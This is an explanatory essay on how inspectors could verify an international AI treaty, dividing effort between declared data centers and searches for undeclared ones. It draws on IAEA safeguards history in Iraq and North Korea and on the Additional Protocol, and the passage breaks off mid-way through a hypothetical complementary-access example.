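# Monitoring Declared Data Centers or Searching for Undeclared Ones: How to Divide the Effort of Verifying an AI Treaty

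## How does monitoring declared sites differ from searching for undeclared ones?

In arms control, verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement keep it. Governments have verified limits on nuclear weapons and nuclear material for decades, and since about 2023 a few researchers have been studying how to verify limits on artificial intelligence (AI). Suppose several states agree to restrict how they train or use the most powerful AI systems, which run in data centers full of specialized chips. A state could break the agreement in a data center that inspectors already visit, or it could build one elsewhere without declaring it.

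Inspectors know where a declared data center is, so they can count its machines, install instruments and come back next month. To catch cheating there, they have to work out what the machines are doing. Inspectors searching for an undeclared data center cannot be sure one exists. If they find nothing, the state may be honest or may have hidden its site well, and the two cases look much the same from outside.

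### Why inspectors start from a declaration

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has the longest experience with this problem. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, which are the inspections, accounting and surveillance the agency uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. A state reports its nuclear material and describes its facilities, and inspectors compare the report with what they find.

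Inspectors start with a declaration from the state under suspicion. The state knows where its facilities are and the inspectors don't, so a declaration saves them a great deal of work. It also gives them specific claims to test, such as a quantity or a location. And if the state must report every facility of a certain kind, leaving one out is itself a breach, so inspectors who find an unreported facility don't have to prove that anyone was building a bomb there.

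The body that verifies a treaty usually has no power to punish violations. The IAEA reports apparent violations to governments, mainly through the UN Security Council, and those governments decide what to do. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA rules out absolute assurance. It aims to provide "credible assurances" and to deter violations, since a state that expects early detection has less reason to attempt one.

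Inspectors check whether a state's declaration is correct, meaning that what it reports is true, and whether it is complete, meaning that it reports everything it should. Suppose a state declares one data center with 20,000 AI chips, and inspectors count 20,000 there. If the state also runs 8,000 chips in a converted warehouse at the other end of the country, the declaration is correct but incomplete, and recounting the chips in the data center will not reveal the warehouse. An error in a declaration can, however, suggest that it is also incomplete. If inspectors had counted only 17,000 chips in the data center, the missing 3,000 would be a reason to suspect another site.

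IAEA training slides use "correctness" for assurance about the material a state has declared and "completeness" for assurance that it has no undeclared material. Assurance of completeness is much harder to give because it is a claim about the whole country. According to an article in the IAEA Bulletin, inspectors cannot deal with completeness effectively unless the state cooperates closely, and safeguards began with checks of correctness.

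### Three places where a violation can occur

The IAEA glossary lists three detection objectives for states with comprehensive agreements, which cover all nuclear material in peaceful activities. These objectives apply fairly well to AI.

A violation can occur in **declared activity at a declared site**. Under a nuclear treaty, a state might remove reported material from a reported facility. Under an AI treaty, a developer might report a training run but misstate what it trained, or accurately report a run that breaks a rule. Routine inspections can help detect such violations. Inspectors visit the site regularly to check records and take measurements at points agreed in advance.

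**Undeclared activity at a declared site** is work that the state has not reported, in a building, room or machine at a location the inspectors know. The glossary's example is a reactor under safeguards whose operator secretly inserts uranium targets, irradiates them to make plutonium and removes them. A data center operator could similarly train an unreported model at night on chips supposedly used to answer customers' questions. Routine inspections help here too, if they cover the site's whole capacity and not just the reported work. Inspectors also need to check the facility's design, because a locked hall missing from the floor plans will not show up in the operator's records.

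An **undeclared site** is a facility that the state has failed to report at all. The IAEA's definition includes facilities that are closed down or still under construction, which would matter for data centers because a half-built one is already a sign of intent. Routine inspections cannot cover undeclared sites. The IAEA can ask for a special inspection when it considers a state's information inadequate, and since 1997 the Additional Protocol has given it a more regular right, called complementary access, in states that accept the protocol. Other treaties provide for challenge inspections, in which one party usually asks inspectors to visit a place it suspects.

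All of these rights are useful only when somebody already has a place in mind. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, told its board in December 1991 that no inspectorate could search a whole country blindly. Satellite images, informants and intelligence from governments have to narrow the search first, so much of the effort goes into gathering information before any inspector travels.

### Why proposed AI agreements attach rules to hardware

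An AI model is a computer file, so anyone who has it can copy it onto a disk, and nothing about it is visible from outside the building where it is stored. Even examining the model itself is of limited use, because present techniques for understanding a model's inner workings are inadequate for proving anything reliably to another party, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists that does not represent the UN's position.

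The brief therefore focuses on computing hardware, for five reasons. Developers cannot do without it, and the computation used to train leading models has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade. Large clusters of chips are conspicuous. Governments can withhold chips in a way they cannot withhold algorithms. Computation is measurable. Finally, few companies control the supply, and one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

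Other inputs are less useful for verification, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND that has not been formally peer reviewed. Electricity has too many other uses, and stored data and algorithms take up too little space.

An AI chip is a processor specialized for training or running AI models, such as Google's TPU or a graphics processor (GPU) made for data centers. Chips differ widely in speed, so researchers often count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single H100, a GPU that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. A data center houses the chips and supplies their power and cooling. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need up to 7 megawatts, and the rest of the servers, the network and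 the cooling add considerably to that. People therefore commonly give the size of a data center in megawatts.

A compute threshold is the amount of computation, or of computing capacity, above which an agreement's rules apply. The two versions are related by simple arithmetic. An H100 can perform at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in the number format common in training. Running at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days (7.8 million seconds), it performs

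0.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 7.8 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations.

A little over 3,000 such chips would thus take three months to reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Inspectors can check a limit on capacity by counting chips, but to check a limit on operations they must know what the chips did and for how long.

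Opinions differ on how much hardware a violation would take. Baker and colleagues set their scope at thousands of high-end chips running for several months, though they say a practical limit might be in the hundreds of thousands. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an opinion piece by researchers who consider a global pause on training feasible, says that a small model trained on one computer may be impossible to detect, but that going significantly beyond OpenAI's Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. By the arithmetic above, 5,000 H100s draw 3.5 megawatts and 200,000 draw 140 megawatts. Inspectors have a far easier search if the agreement is concerned only with violations on the larger scale.

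Hardware is still an imperfect basis for verification. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that developers can rent capacity in another jurisdiction. As chips and algorithms improve, smaller clusters will be able to do work that now requires large ones. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could hold back a given capability forever, and that it is unclear whether an advanced model has to run at large scale to be dangerous.

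### What governments have agreed so far

As of late November 2026, governments have set up talks and warning systems for AI. In September the United States and China agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue was to meet by November. The two governments' official statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), are nearly identical, except that the American statement uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese one uses "AI".

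Before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). On the day of the meeting, the details of the incident channel were still undecided (Veja, *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*). Afterwards, Bessent announced an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The presidents are to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

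A wider group has signed a declaration that France initiated. The signatories include the governments of Canada, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, and the companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* They commit to share information and give early warning of serious incidents, but the text is not binding. More than 30 political leaders have also endorsed creating an international AI agency, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

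None of the reported terms includes a right of inspection or a duty to declare data centers that inspectors could check. Such a duty looks politically distant. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The United States does restrict computing power unilaterally. AsiaOne reported that the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips in the week of the summit, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centers abroad. But one state imposes export restrictions on another, and they do not require anyone to admit inspectors to a data center.

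### What an inspector would have to establish

For an agreement that did include inspection, Baker and colleagues adapted an IAEA framework to computing. Inspectors would need to show that declared uses of large-scale computing comply with the rules, that known data centers account for all of their computing, and that no large hidden clusters exist. (A cluster is the computing equipment; one data center can house several.) The table divides these conditions further and matches them to the three places where a violation could occur.

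| What inspectors must establish | A violation they would look for | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Declared work took place as reported | A developer gives a false account of how it trained a model | Declared activity, declared site |
| Declared work obeys the rules | A developer openly deploys a model that lacks a required approval | Declared activity, declared site |
| Declared clusters did no other large-scale work | An operator trains an unreported model on reported chips | Undeclared activity, declared site |
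| Known data centers contain no undeclared clusters | An operator leaves a hall of servers off its list | Undeclared activity, declared site |
| No large clusters exist elsewhere | A state runs a hidden data center, or many small clusters under one owner | Undeclared site |

If every check works, together they rule out any large violation, with one exception that Baker and colleagues point out. A violator could do half of the forbidden work on declared chips and half on hidden ones, and stay below the threshold in both places. They suggest adding a margin, for instance by setting the threshold for each check at half of the overall one.

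A violator who wants to avoid detection will choose the route where detection is least likely, so the system is about as good as its weakest part. Suppose inspectors would catch 95 percent of false reports, 90 percent of unreported work on declared chips and 20 percent of hidden data centers. A violator who knows these figures would build a hidden data center, and the chance of detection would be 20 percent even if inspectors raised their catch rate for unreported work from 90 to 99 percent.

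The rule is too simple because it ignores what each route requires of the violator. A secret data center needs a building, a power supply, thousands of chips that nobody misses and a staff who keep quiet, whereas an unreported training run uses equipment that is already there. A state might well prefer the easier route, even at a somewhat higher risk of being caught. Instruments on declared chips can't detect chips in a warehouse elsewhere, but a whistleblower program, interviews with staff and national intelligence can expose a violation in any of the three places. Baker and colleagues think these tools could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation, while their hardware-based methods would probably remain open to circumvention until research has advanced substantially.

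A verification body has limited inspectors, instruments and analysts, and those it assigns to declared sites are not available to search for undeclared ones. It has to decide how to divide them, even though close monitoring of declared sites gives a violator a reason to go elsewhere, and a search that finds nothing may have missed a hidden site.

For two decades the IAEA concentrated on declared material at declared facilities. In 1991 it learned that Iraq had been doing undeclared nuclear work. When critics objected to the agency's wish to search for such work, its head, Hans Blix, replied in 1995 by comparing a focus on declared sites to hunting for a lost key under the street lamp because it is easier to look there.

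## How did Iraq hide a weapons program beside inspected facilities?

In the 1980s, the IAEA inspected only what Iraq had declared. Iraq had ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and reported its nuclear material to the agency. About twice a year, inspectors visited two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a fuel store at the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Center, a few kilometers south of Baghdad. According to Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, these areas made up not much more than a quarter of the site. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a training series from PNNL, an American national laboratory, a former inspector recalls the same four locations and hundreds of buildings around them.

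Israel had bombed another reactor at Tuwaitha in June 1981, just before it was due to start. Iraq then surrounded the site with an earth bank at least 30 meters high to protect it from air attack. Demetrius Perricos, who led the first inspection after the Gulf War, told PNNL that the earlier inspectors did not know what was happening behind it.

### What the inspectors checked

The most sensitive material at Tuwaitha was the reactor fuel. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Uranium is highly enriched at 20 percent or more and weapon-grade at about 90 percent. *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright 1997) lists 175 highly enriched fuel elements from France and the Soviet Union, containing 39.5 kilograms of uranium enriched to an average of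 84 percent. By comparison, Iraq's planners set 15 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium as their first production goal.

Inspectors checked the fuel against Iraq's records to make sure none was missing, and did so again in November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait. According to a British minister's statement to Parliament (Hansard, 1990), the IAEA announced on 27 November that it could account for all the material under safeguards, and as far as anyone knows this was true.

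Iraq supplied a large weapons program with uranium it had never declared, so this uranium did not appear in the accounts that inspectors were checking. In July 1991, Iraq admitted to having nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium in various chemical forms. According to Thorne, it had bought some of this from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, and extracted the rest from phosphate ore at a fertilizer plant.

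Inspectors had no routine right to enter the other buildings at Tuwaitha, and the agency had little evidence to justify asking for a special inspection. Thorne recalls years of speculation in the press but no hard information. Governments knew somewhat more. According to Hansard (1991), Britain had said several times before the war that it suspected a covert Iraqi weapons program. Baute, who later headed the IAEA's Iraq office, says in *Timeline Iraq* (2004) that governments generally expected treaty members to keep their promises, and so saw the agency's job as checking what those states declared. Baute calls this the mistake of the whole community.

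Iraq even misused one of the reactors under inspection. Its scientists secretly made uranium fuel, irradiated it in the Soviet-supplied reactor and separated plutonium from it in a nearby laboratory. They obtained about 5 grams in total, including plutonium from a spent fuel element that had been exempt from safeguards. A bomb takes kilograms, but the episode is still important evidence about inspection, because inspectors missed the misuse at one of the few places in the country they visited regularly.

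### Where Iraq did the work

After the Israeli attack, Iraq decided to enrich uranium in secret. Its preferred method was electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS), which the United States had used for the Hiroshima bomb. An EMIS machine, or separator, gives uranium atoms an electric charge and sends them through a magnetic field. The lighter uranium-235 follows a slightly tighter curve and lands in a separate collector. The process is slow and expensive, and the United States had abandoned it after the war. Its advantages for Iraq were that much of the science was in open literature and the main equipment was not on any export control list.

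Work began at Tuwaitha in 1982, and Iraqi scientists first separated uranium there in January 1986. Larger separators began operating in the site's Building 80 the following year. Other parts of the program spread across the country. The table gives their positions when American-led forces began bombing Iraq in January 1991, as Albright and the IAEA's inspectors later reconstructed them.

| Site | Location | Work | State in January 1991 |
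|---|---|---|---|
| Tuwaitha | Just south of Baghdad | EMIS development, plutonium separation and early weapon research, beside the inspected reactors | Four larger separators in Building 80 since 1987 |
| Tarmiya | About 60 km north of Baghdad | EMIS on an industrial scale | 8 of 90 planned separators installed |
| Ash Sharqat | About 200 km northwest of Baghdad | A duplicate of Tarmiya | Buildings 80–90 percent complete, no separators |
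| Rashdiya | Northern edge of Baghdad | Gas centrifuges, another enrichment method | Development work, with a hall for 50 machines nearly ready |
| Al Jesira | Near Mosul, in the north | Uranium compounds to feed the separators | Production plant in place since 1990 |
| Al Atheer | South of Baghdad | Weapon design and production | Under construction |

The Tarmiya plant covered about 800,000 square meters, and in 1987 Iraq signed a contract of about $110 million with a Yugoslav company to construct the buildings. Iraq buried the power lines to conceal how much electricity the plant used. It wanted a second plant, at Ash Sharqat, so that one might survive if an enemy found the other, and it employed only Iraqi builders there, which made a leak abroad less likely. The whole program cost more than three billion dollars, according to *An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq* by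 Dillon and Baute, who both led the team that the IAEA set up to investigate the program.

Even so, Tuwaitha remained at the center of the program. Dillon and Baute place most of the development work there, apart from the centrifuge project. By Iraq's own figures, the separators in Building 80 at Tuwaitha had made about 640 grams of enriched uranium by the end of 1990, compared with 685 grams at Tarmiya. So nearly half of the enriched uranium that Iraq admitted producing this way came from a site that IAEA inspectors had been visiting throughout. The total was far too little for a weapon, and only a few grams were highly enriched.

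### How the program came to light

On 3 April 1991, after the coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council set the terms of a ceasefire in Resolution 687. Iraq had to declare everything it had that was relevant to nuclear weapons. The IAEA was to inspect, then remove or destroy what it found. It could also inspect undeclared sites that the Special Commission, a new UN body, designated.

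Iraq first replied that it had nothing to declare. After the agency objected, Iraq sent a second declaration on 27 April. It listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and the plant that extracted uranium from phosphate, according to FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a collection of extracts from the agency's reports. It omitted Tarmiya, Ash Sharqat, Al Atheer, Al Jesira and Rashdiya.

The first inspection began on 14 May. At Tuwaitha the team found wrecked buildings, many stripped of equipment, and signs that somebody had damaged the site further after the bombing to hide traces of earlier work. Inspectors located most of the declared nuclear material, including fuel that Iraq had moved to pits on farmland during the war. They also went to Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory. Thorne says the huge electrical load and the rows of identical distribution cabinets did not fit that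 description, but the team could not tell what the plant was for.

Part of the answer came from a veteran of the wartime American bomb program who had seen such a plant before. In Vienna, he sorted the team's photographs into two piles. Perricos told PNNL that the veteran identified one building as the place for enriching uranium to about 5 percent and the other as the place for enriching it further. Meanwhile, American reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs, which were magnets from the separators, near Tuwaitha just after the inspectors had left.

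In late June a second team tried to find the discs. Guards refused to let it into a military camp at Abu Ghraib, and by the time Iraq allowed it in three days later, the equipment was gone. Intelligence then indicated that the equipment was at another camp, near Falluja, and this time the inspectors arrived without warning. While guards argued with the team at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with equipment, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots.

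On 7 July, Iraq admitted to its enrichment program, and eleven days later the IAEA's board found that it had broken its safeguards agreement. Iraq still denied working on a weapon. On 15 August, in Resolution 707, the Security Council declared Iraq in material breach of the ceasefire terms. It demanded a full, final and complete disclosure, unrestricted access for inspectors, and a halt to almost all nuclear activity. The IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991) records part of this.

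Inspectors found proof of the weapons program in Iraq's own documents. In September, again acting on intelligence, they searched two office buildings in central Baghdad and found trunks full of technical reports. Iraqi officials took the trunks by force, kept them for about six hours and removed the papers on weapon design. But some inspectors had hidden documents in their clothing, including a progress report that identified Al Atheer as the planned site for developing and producing weapons. At the second building, Iraqi authorities held the team in a parking lot for several days because it refused to hand over what it had collected. In October, Iraq admitted that it had done weapons research and that Al Atheer was part of it.

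Defectors mattered more for uncovering what inspectors had still not found. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the minister in charge of the program, left Iraq in August 1995. The government feared what he might say, so it hurried to give the agency its own version first and handed over more than 500,000 pages of documents. According to Dillon and Baute, the agency's later meeting with Kamel added little to the nuclear information it had already obtained in Iraq. Inspectors established only after his departure that Rashdiya had been the center of the centrifuge work, although they had made a cursory visit there in 1991.

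The inspectors' record in Iraq is a poor guide to how well an ordinary inspectorate would do. Iraq had just lost a war and was under sanctions, and Dillon and Baute describe the inspectors' rights of access as "far beyond anything that a state would voluntarily concede". Even with those rights and foreign intelligence, inspectors needed about two months to expose the enrichment plants, five to get an admission about weapons, and four years to find the centrifuge site and learn of a plan to use the reactor fuel.

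### The plan to take the inspected fuel

In August 1990, soon after Iraq invaded Kuwait, its leadership ordered a crash program to take the highly enriched fuel under safeguards, because Iraq's own enrichment was still years from producing enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. Kamel wanted a nuclear explosive within six months.

Most of the work was to take place at Tuwaitha. One group, Project 601, would dissolve the fuel elements and extract the uranium in a French-built laboratory with thick radiation shielding. Another, Project 602, would then turn the uranium into metal. Iraq also planned to send some of the fuel to Rashdiya for further enrichment, but the centrifuges there were well behind schedule.

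For much of that autumn, Iraqi engineers prepared to process the fuel while it stayed where it was. In November, the inspectors counted it and found none missing. Iraq planned to start processing the fuel after they left and have the metal ready by April 1991, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. Iraq knew roughly how long it had before the next inspection. Hansard (1990) records a British minister saying in May 1990 that the IAEA and the inspected state kept the dates of future inspections confidential between themselves, so the inspected state knew them.

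According to Albright, Iraq planned to process one fuel element a day, starting with the fresh and lightly irradiated ones because they were the easiest to handle. These 107 elements contained about 26 kilograms of uranium in total. Iraq would have needed three and a half months to process them, and the agency's visits in 1990 had been about seven months apart. If Iraq had allowed the next inspection, it would probably have exposed the diversion, but by then Iraq could have extracted much of the uranium.

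By mid-January 1991 the extraction plant had passed tests run without radioactive material, and workers had cut the ends off one fresh fuel element. Coalition aircraft began bombing Iraq on 17 January. They destroyed the laboratory without knowing what it was for, and Iraq never extracted any of the uranium.

Iraq has denied that it considered diverting highly enriched fuel before it invaded Kuwait. Albright doubts this, though no document settles the question. He cites a 1987 Iraqi study that calculated how much faster Tarmiya could reach its goal if it started with 1.7 tonnes of uranium enriched to 2.5 percent. Iraq had 1.77 tonnes of uranium from Italy under safeguards, enriched to 2.6 percent. The study's author said he did not know about that stock and had used the figures he was given.

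Iraq is evidence of weak monitoring at a declared site at least as much as of a failure to search for undeclared ones. Building 80, the plutonium work in the inspected reactor, and the plan to take the inspected fuel were all connected to declared activities. Accounts of the case tend to emphasize the hidden plants. *Good News From Iraq* (Goldschmidt and Dalton, 2012) describes the program as "totally separate from its declared civilian nuclear activities", which is accurate for Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat but not for the program as a whole.

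The remedies would have differed too. To find Tarmiya, the agency needed somebody to tell it where to look. At Tuwaitha it needed permission to enter more buildings, which would have added little cost because inspectors already went there twice a year. Detecting the crash program would have required more frequent checks, or instruments that raised an alarm when somebody moved the fuel. An AI inspectorate that came twice a year to count the chips in one hall of a data center would have all three gaps.

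Baute argues that if the agency had already had the wider powers it gained in 1997, Iraq could not have done most of its secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. That seems right about Tuwaitha. But if Iraq had expected inspectors in Building 80, it might have put its separators somewhere else from the start, and it had the money to do so.

### How close Iraq came to a weapon

Iraq could have obtained weapons material from its declared fuel years sooner than from its hidden plants. Estimates of the plants' output fell as inspectors learned more. In 1991 IAEA inspectors thought that Tarmiya, once complete, would make 12 to 15 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year, and a few of them thought it could exceed 20. They based these estimates on the equipment they had seen and on Iraqi scientists who claimed to have solved most of the technical problems.

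Albright later studied the monthly progress reports that inspectors had seized, and was less impressed. In November 1990, their best month, the eight separators at Tarmiya ran at about 5 percent of their design output. He concluded that Iraq was very unlikely to have had its first 15 kilograms from the plant before mid-1993, or before 1992 if it had started with partly enriched uranium. He thought a further delay of a year or two was probable. Counting centrifuges too, he guessed that Iraq would have had enough material for one bomb by 1995 and for almost 20 by the end of the century. He calls these figures speculative, and they assume that the program would eventually have worked.

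The crash program could have been much quicker. The IAEA's investigators concluded that Iraq could not have met Kamel's six-month deadline, but several of them thought it could have finished an explosive device by the end of 1991, perhaps by the middle of the year. Iraq still had to complete the explosive lenses that compress the uranium and the initiator that starts the chain reaction, and to make the metal parts. In its formal estimate, quoted in NTI's *Iraq Nuclear Overview*, the agency addressed only the material, not a working bomb, and concluded that Iraq could have had enough highly enriched uranium for a single low-yield device by the end of 1991.

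Iraq was further from having a weapon it could deliver by missile. The design nearing completion in early 1991 was about 120 centimeters across, too wide for the warhead of Iraq's Al Hussein missile, which had room for 70 to 80 centimeters. Iraq said a larger missile would not have been ready until 1993.

Some of this will stay in dispute because much of the evidence comes from the Iraqi government. Iraq insisted that it had never reached engineering drawings for the weapon. Dillon and Baute found that hard to believe, and the agency decided to assume that Iraq knew how to build a weapon. It found no sign that Iraq had built one or had produced more than a few grams of weapon-usable material of its own.

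## What did the Additional Protocol let inspectors do?

While Iraq was enriching uranium in Building 80 at Tuwaitha, the IAEA already had the right to carry out special inspections, which might have gotten its inspectors inside. This right comes from INFCIRC/153, the model text on which the agency has based its agreements with the Non-Proliferation Treaty's non-nuclear-weapon members since 1972. These agreements extend safeguards to material that a state has failed to report, and they allow special inspections of places that routine inspections don't cover.

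### The special inspection and North Korea

The agency made almost no use of this right for twenty years. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) quotes the relevant clauses from North Korea's agreement, which help explain why. The agency must first consult the state and get its agreement to enter additional places. If the two disagree, they must go through a dispute procedure, unless the agency's board of governors decides that access is essential and urgent. The agency also needs grounds for doubting the state, which it had lacked in Iraq.

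A request for a special inspection also amounts to an accusation. Hans Blix told the UN Security Council, in a briefing published by the IAEA (1993), that his officials had first asked North Korea for an informal visit because it would be less dramatic. The agency had never before used a special inspection at an undeclared site.

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. A month later it reported that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, when it extracted a small quantity from damaged reactor fuel. It had done this in a plant it called the Radiochemical Laboratory at Nyongbyon, its main nuclear center. Separating plutonium leaves radioactive waste. The mix of isotopes in the plutonium and in the waste depends on the history of the fuel, so samples of the two should match.

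Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and the two did not match. Blix compared them to two gloves from different pairs. The mismatch suggested that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared and waste it had not shown anyone. The analysis also suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, but it could not show whether the undeclared amount was grams or kilograms.

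The agency searched for the missing waste, which is much harder to hide than plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but by Blix's figures each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic meters of waste. Satellite pictures from another government showed two likely waste stores at Nyongbyon. One was a building that North Korea had let two agency officials visit in September 1992. They saw a single story containing military equipment, but pictures taken during its construction showed a lower floor that landscaping now hid. At the other site, somebody had recently covered what looked like a waste store with earth, erased the road to it and planted trees. The agency recognized the layout because it resembled the waste site at Tuwaitha.

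North Korea replied that both sites were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear work. It also objected to the agency's use of information from a third party. Blix answered that a state could not exempt a place from inspection by calling it military, and he offered arrangements to protect legitimate secrets. On 9 February 1993 he formally requested a special inspection, and on 25 February the board declared access essential and urgent.

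On 12 March, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April, the board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. In May, the council called on North Korea to honor its agreement, with thirteen members in favor and China and Pakistan abstaining, according to a United Nations account. In June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, the United States persuaded North Korea to suspend it and accept normal inspections of its seven declared sites. By November, the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported, North Korea was keeping inspectors out of those sites as well.

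The demand for a special inspection did not get inspectors into either waste site. It did give the board a clear violation to report, because North Korea's refusal broke its agreement whether or not it had any undeclared plutonium. The suspicion began with samples from a declared plant. Careful measurement there gave inspectors a reason to look elsewhere and an idea of what to look for, so money spent on declared sites can also help find undeclared ones.

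### What a state has to declare

After the Iraq and North Korea cases, the IAEA tightened its inspections as far as its existing powers allowed. Further measures required new legal authority, according to an IAEA booklet, and in May 1997 the agency's board approved the model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540). A state accepts the Protocol separately, in addition to its older safeguards agreement. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints the text.

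To the nuclear material and facilities that states already reported, Article 2 adds much of the industry and research around them, including:

- a map of each nuclear site, with a general description of every building on it
- research on the nuclear fuel cycle that the government funds, authorizes or controls, even if it involves no nuclear material
- factories that make certain equipment, such as rotor tubes for centrifuges, and the scale of their operations
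- uranium mines and the plants that concentrate their ore
- any place with more than ten tonnes of uranium that is not yet pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment
- exports of listed equipment, reported every quarter with the quantity and destination
- plans for developing the fuel cycle over the next ten years

Some of these items closely match the gaps in inspections of Iraq. Under the Protocol, Iraq would have had to describe every building on the nuclear site at Tuwaitha and what went on inside. Its undeclared uranium came to about forty times the threshold at which a state must now report uranium at a single location. The duties are weaker for private research. If a company works on enrichment without government money or control, the state need only make "every reasonable effort" to report the work.

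A government can still leave a secret plant out of its declaration, but it then has to keep a much longer document consistent with everything the agency can learn from other sources. When one state reports an export, the agency can ask the buyer to confirm it. The agency can also compare site maps with satellite pictures and look in scientific articles for research that the state has not mentioned. The state must supply most of the declaration within 180 days of the Protocol's entry into force and update it every May, so it has to repeat any false statement or explain the change.

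One weakness is that the state itself draws the boundary of each site. It has to include nearby installations that provide essential services, such as waste stores and shielded rooms for handling radioactive material, but it may leave out a neighboring building that supposedly has another purpose. The agency can ask what happens in that building if it thinks the building might be connected with the site. Baute's view that the Protocol would have kept Iraq from using undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha therefore depends partly on where Iraq would have drawn the boundary.

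### Where inspectors may go

Article 4 sets the terms of complementary access. Inspectors may not "mechanistically or systematically" verify the wider declaration, so they cannot visit every listed mine and workshop in turn. Articles 4 to 6 specify why inspectors may visit each kind of place and what they may do there.

| Place | When inspectors may go | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on a declared nuclear site | On a selective basis, with no prior question | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, apply seals |
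| Declared mines, and places with declared raw uranium, exempted material or certain wastes | On a selective basis, with no prior question | Look around, count and sample material, measure radiation, examine records |
| Decommissioned facilities | To confirm that the facility is out of use | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, apply seals |
| Declared research and manufacturing locations, and the destinations of imported equipment | To resolve a question or an inconsistency | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, examine production and shipping records |
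| Any other location the agency specifies | To resolve a question or an inconsistency | Take environmental samples; look around and measure radiation only if the samples leave the matter open |

The Protocol did more to help inspectors find undeclared work at declared sites than to help them find undeclared sites. The right of access is strongest at declared sites, where inspectors can ask to enter any building even if they suspect nothing. For a place the state has never mentioned, the agency needs a specific question, and its inspectors may at first only take samples there and in the immediate vicinity. If the state is "unable" to let them in, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency at adjacent locations or in some other way.

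Environmental sampling means collecting dust, soil, water, plants or air and testing it for traces of nuclear work. Inspectors often wipe surfaces with cotton swabs, and laboratories then measure the isotopes in individual particles. Handling uranium tends to scatter particles that are very hard to remove completely, so a state that empties a building before inspectors arrive may still leave evidence in it. This method would not work for detecting servers that had been moved out, because they leave no such particles.

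The agency has to give at least 24 hours' notice for a visit under the Additional Protocol. If its inspectors are already at a site for a routine inspection or to check the design of a facility, they can ask to enter another building there on two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. Under the older agreement, routine inspections usually require a week's notice, or 24 hours at the most sensitive facilities. The agency may also make some routine inspections unannounced, although it should tell the state roughly when to expect them whenever practicable.

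Inspectors cannot make much use of short-notice access while they wait for a visa, so the Protocol requires the state to issue multiple-entry visas, valid for at least a year, within a month of a request. A new inspector also counts as accepted unless the state objects within three months, whereas under INFCIRC/153 each inspector needed the state's explicit approval.

### One visit, from question to result

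Suppose country A reports that it has exported 200 frequency changers, devices that control the speed of centrifuge motors, to a factory in country B. The agency asks B to confirm the shipment, and B has 60 days to answer. B replies that the devices arrived and that the factory uses them to run textile machinery.

Analysts in Vienna find this odd. Satellite pictures show a heavy new power line and a second fence, and the company has no record of selling cloth. The agency asks B to explain the inconsistency, as it must before requesting access unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. B's answer explains the fence but not the power line.

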